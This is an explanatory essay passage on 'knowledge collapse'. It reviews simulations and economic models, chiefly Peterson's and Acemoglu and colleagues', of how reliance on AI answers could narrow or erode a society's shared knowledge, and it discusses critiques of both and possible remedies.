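A society can also lose knowledge without anybody reading anything false, if people gradually stop learning less common things. Peterson (2024) simulates this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* and defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. For example, a book may still be in an archive but be of no help because everybody thinks it isn't worth the trip.

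The simulation represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Peterson offers the curve as a metaphor, not as a claim about the shape of truth. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose one of three options:

- Pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, which stands for something like reading a book or working in an archive.
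- Pay less for a draw from the middle of the curve, with everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre cut off. This stands for reading an AI summary.
- Do nothing.

Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the 100 most recent draws, whoever made them. Each person's reward depends on how much closer their draw brings the public curve to the true one. When the public has neglected the tails, a rare draw brings a larger reward, which gives people a reason to look for one. But they can't know in advance what a draw will be worth, so they judge by the rewards each kind brought in earlier rounds. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over. It treats the public curve it inherits as everything there is to know, so it searches a range that may already be too narrow.

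Peterson measures the gap between the public curve p and the true curve q with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

| Price of the AI draw | Distance from the truth after nine generations | Compared with no discount |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a full draw | 0.09 | |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 2.4 times as far |
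| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 4.4 times as far |

The last column is calculated from the distances. Peterson's text gives 2.3 and 3.2 times, but 3.2 doesn't fit the distances printed beside it.

Making one kind of knowledge easier to get therefore left the public knowing less overall. Nobody had to use the easier kind, but people chose it because it suited them individually, and each draw from it moved the public curve towards the middle for everybody.

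The result depends partly on how quickly people learn what rare knowledge is worth. When they learn fast, they notice that full draws are worth more and go back to them, which makes up for even a fairly large discount. The result also depends on whether the model includes generations. Without them, the public loses some of the tails but the loss doesn't get worse over time, so Peterson doesn't count it as a collapse. With them, the loss compounds, and it hardly matters whether a new generation arrives every three rounds or every 20.

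The most important setting in the model is where the AI's knowledge stops. On an ordinary bell curve, a cutoff at 0.25 standard deviations leaves out about 80% of what there is to know, a cutoff at 0.75 leaves out about 45%, and a cutoff at two leaves out about 5%. Peterson finds great damage at 0.25 and minimal effect at two. So the model predicts collapse if AI answers omit a large part of what there is to know, and little harm if they omit only the most obscure part.

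### Do answer engines cut off the tail?

Language models without search strongly favour well-known answers. Peterson asked two small models, Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian, with about 68 million speakers, came up 508 times, while sign languages, which about 72 million people use, came up once. Both models are now old, but the newer models that recommended research papers from memory similarly favoured famous papers.

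Answer engines do search, but the audits disagree about whether they reach less far into the tail than ordinary search results do. The data from Aral and colleagues support the assumption best, but even there the tail is thinner rather than missing. No audit found anything like a cutoff at 0.75 standard deviations.

The assumption fits the answers' text better than their links. An engine can cite an obscure site for a commonplace fact, and the reader then learns nothing unusual. The MIT audit found less variety of meaning in the text, and the neglect of disputed comments in Reddit's AI search is also evidence about text. People rarely open the citations, so the links matter less than they otherwise would.

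Peterson's simulation also holds AI to a stricter standard than most people's real alternative, because it compares AI with a fair draw from the whole of human knowledge. People with a question usually turned to the first page of Google, which already favoured popular sites. Replacing that page with an AI answer loses much less than replacing a book with a summary, which is closer to Peterson's example. The simulation could still be right about students, journalists and researchers, who used to read whole books and articles and now may not.

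A version of the model in which AI answers included rare knowledge less often, instead of never, would fit the audits better. It would presumably predict a milder loss, because some rare knowledge would still become public and people could see its value. The outcome might then depend mostly on how quickly they noticed that value.

### When good advice reduces learning

A later model produces collapse without cutting anything off. The AI's advice is accurate and the people who take it are perfectly rational, but the accuracy itself causes the collapse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of one's own case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. When people make an effort to solve their own problem, they also add a little to the general knowledge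 that everyone shares. For example, a programmer who fixes their own system by tracking down a rare bug may also post an explanation that helps others.

People gain almost nothing personally from that second contribution, so they don't take it into account when deciding how much effort to make. If an AI gives them good advice about their own case, they rationally make less effort. Each of them is better off for now, but the shared stock of general knowledge receives less. The stock also needs constant renewal because the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues write this as

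Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + λ · I · eₜ))

where X is the precision of general knowledge, e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of general knowledge, X, has a precision of 4, people's combined effort adds 1, and change in the world, Σ², adds 0.05 to the uncertainty. Effort raises precision to 5, which leaves an uncertainty of 1/5, or 0.20. Change in the world raises that to 0.25, so precision returns to 1/0.25 = 4 and the stock is stable. If AI advice halves people's effort, so that it adds only 0.5, precision falls to 1/(0.05 + 1/4.5), or about 3.7. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, because knowing one's own case is less useful without the general knowledge to interpret it. People then cut their effort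 again, and the stock falls further.

Whether this stops at some point or continues until nothing is left depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people cut their effort when learning is less rewarding. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward would make people cut their effort by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), a steep response.

The threshold of 4 comes from the case where the stock of knowledge, X, is very small. Changes in the world then erode about Σ²X² of the stock each period, so effort has to replace at least that much. The reward for effort shrinks in proportion to √X, so with an elasticity of ε, effort shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, that exponent is above 2, and effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain the stock.

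Below the critical value, more accurate AI advice lowers the stock of general knowledge to a new stable level above zero. Above the critical value, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate advice raises the amount needed, and once the advice is accurate enough, a community loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with.

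People's welfare first rises with the accuracy of AI advice and then falls. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary from MIT's Stone Center, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". When very many people pool their knowledge, that level approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. By the paper's formula, the fraction is more than 80% whenever effort is elastic enough for a tipping point to exist. Aiming for the sweet spot may therefore be risky, because a regulator would be close to the collapse level without knowing exactly where it is.

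### How far the second model applies

In this theory, anything that helps people pool general knowledge, which is a larger I in the equation, always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues count the internet and older kinds of AI among such tools. An answer engine also helps pool general knowledge when it draws on pages that people wrote to explain how a disease works. But if it tells a user which treatment to choose, given their age and symptoms, it is giving the kind of advice that reduces effort. Today's chatbots do both, often in one answer, so the model doesn't clearly predict that answer engines do harm.

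Acemoglu and colleagues cite the fall in questions on Stack Overflow and the work on Wikipedia after ChatGPT as evidence for the loss of shared knowledge. Both fit the mechanism, though the Wikipedia evidence is weaker. Neither gives a value for the elasticity of effort.

That gap is the main objection in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which calls the model a serious account of a real risk but points out that its central result depends on a quantity Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also objects to the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this with an extension in which AI produces some general knowledge by itself. The worst outcome then reduces society's stock of general knowledge instead of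 eliminating it.

An equally important assumption in this model is that advice about one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge, which is why welfare falls to zero as the advice approaches perfection. The assumption is too strong for many everyday decisions, since a patient who takes the right tablet gets better without understanding the disease. It is more plausible for a doctor who has to judge whether the advice makes sense.

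In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for starting each period with a new group of identical people, so that generations never overlap. Real communities have older members who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability. Experienced people who keep teaching would presumably slow a decline and could give a community time to notice it. They would help less if younger people asked the AI instead.

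Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make personal AI advice less precise so that people still have a reason to learn. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers this politically and competitively infeasible, with a few exceptions, and it is hard to imagine a company promoting a chatbot it had deliberately made less accurate. The paper instead favours investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues' model also supports better pooling of knowledge.

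### What helps people catch a shared error

Other recent models address more directly how a society could keep the ability to correct itself. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) takes a standard model in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others around them, and adds an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In this model, some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve what people end up believing, but only if the AI updates slowly enough.

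The paper also compares one AI for everybody with several AIs, each trained on a local community or a single topic. The local ones improved learning in every setting studied, and replacing them with one global AI made learning worse on at least one subject. This is a theoretical result about simplified agents, but it is a reason to care whether a few companies' engines displace specialist sites and forums, even if those engines are more accurate on average.

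The ability to reject an AI answer matters as well. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a puzzle known as Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, yet it leaves the population no better off, because the more people copy, the fewer keep track of a changing world. The paradox remained when Collins and colleagues added an AI that learns from the population's average. It disappeared when people could override the AI by finding out for themselves after a copied answer turned out to be wrong.

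Correcting a shared error depends on people discovering that the answer was wrong. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they taste the food, but someone who reads a false statement about a medieval treaty may never find out. For questions like that, people depend on a source that disagrees.

More variety among the models could also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reaches this conclusion from experiments in which models train on other models' output. But models from different companies don't necessarily provide that variety, as the Google and Writer models showed.

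The five sources that copied each other 60% of the time were all wrong together on 6% of questions. With a sixth source that is just as unreliable but never copies, all six are wrong together on only 0.6%. The sixth source can't change the majority, but in nine out of ten cases where the five share a mistake, a reader who looks at it will see a contradiction and have a reason to check.
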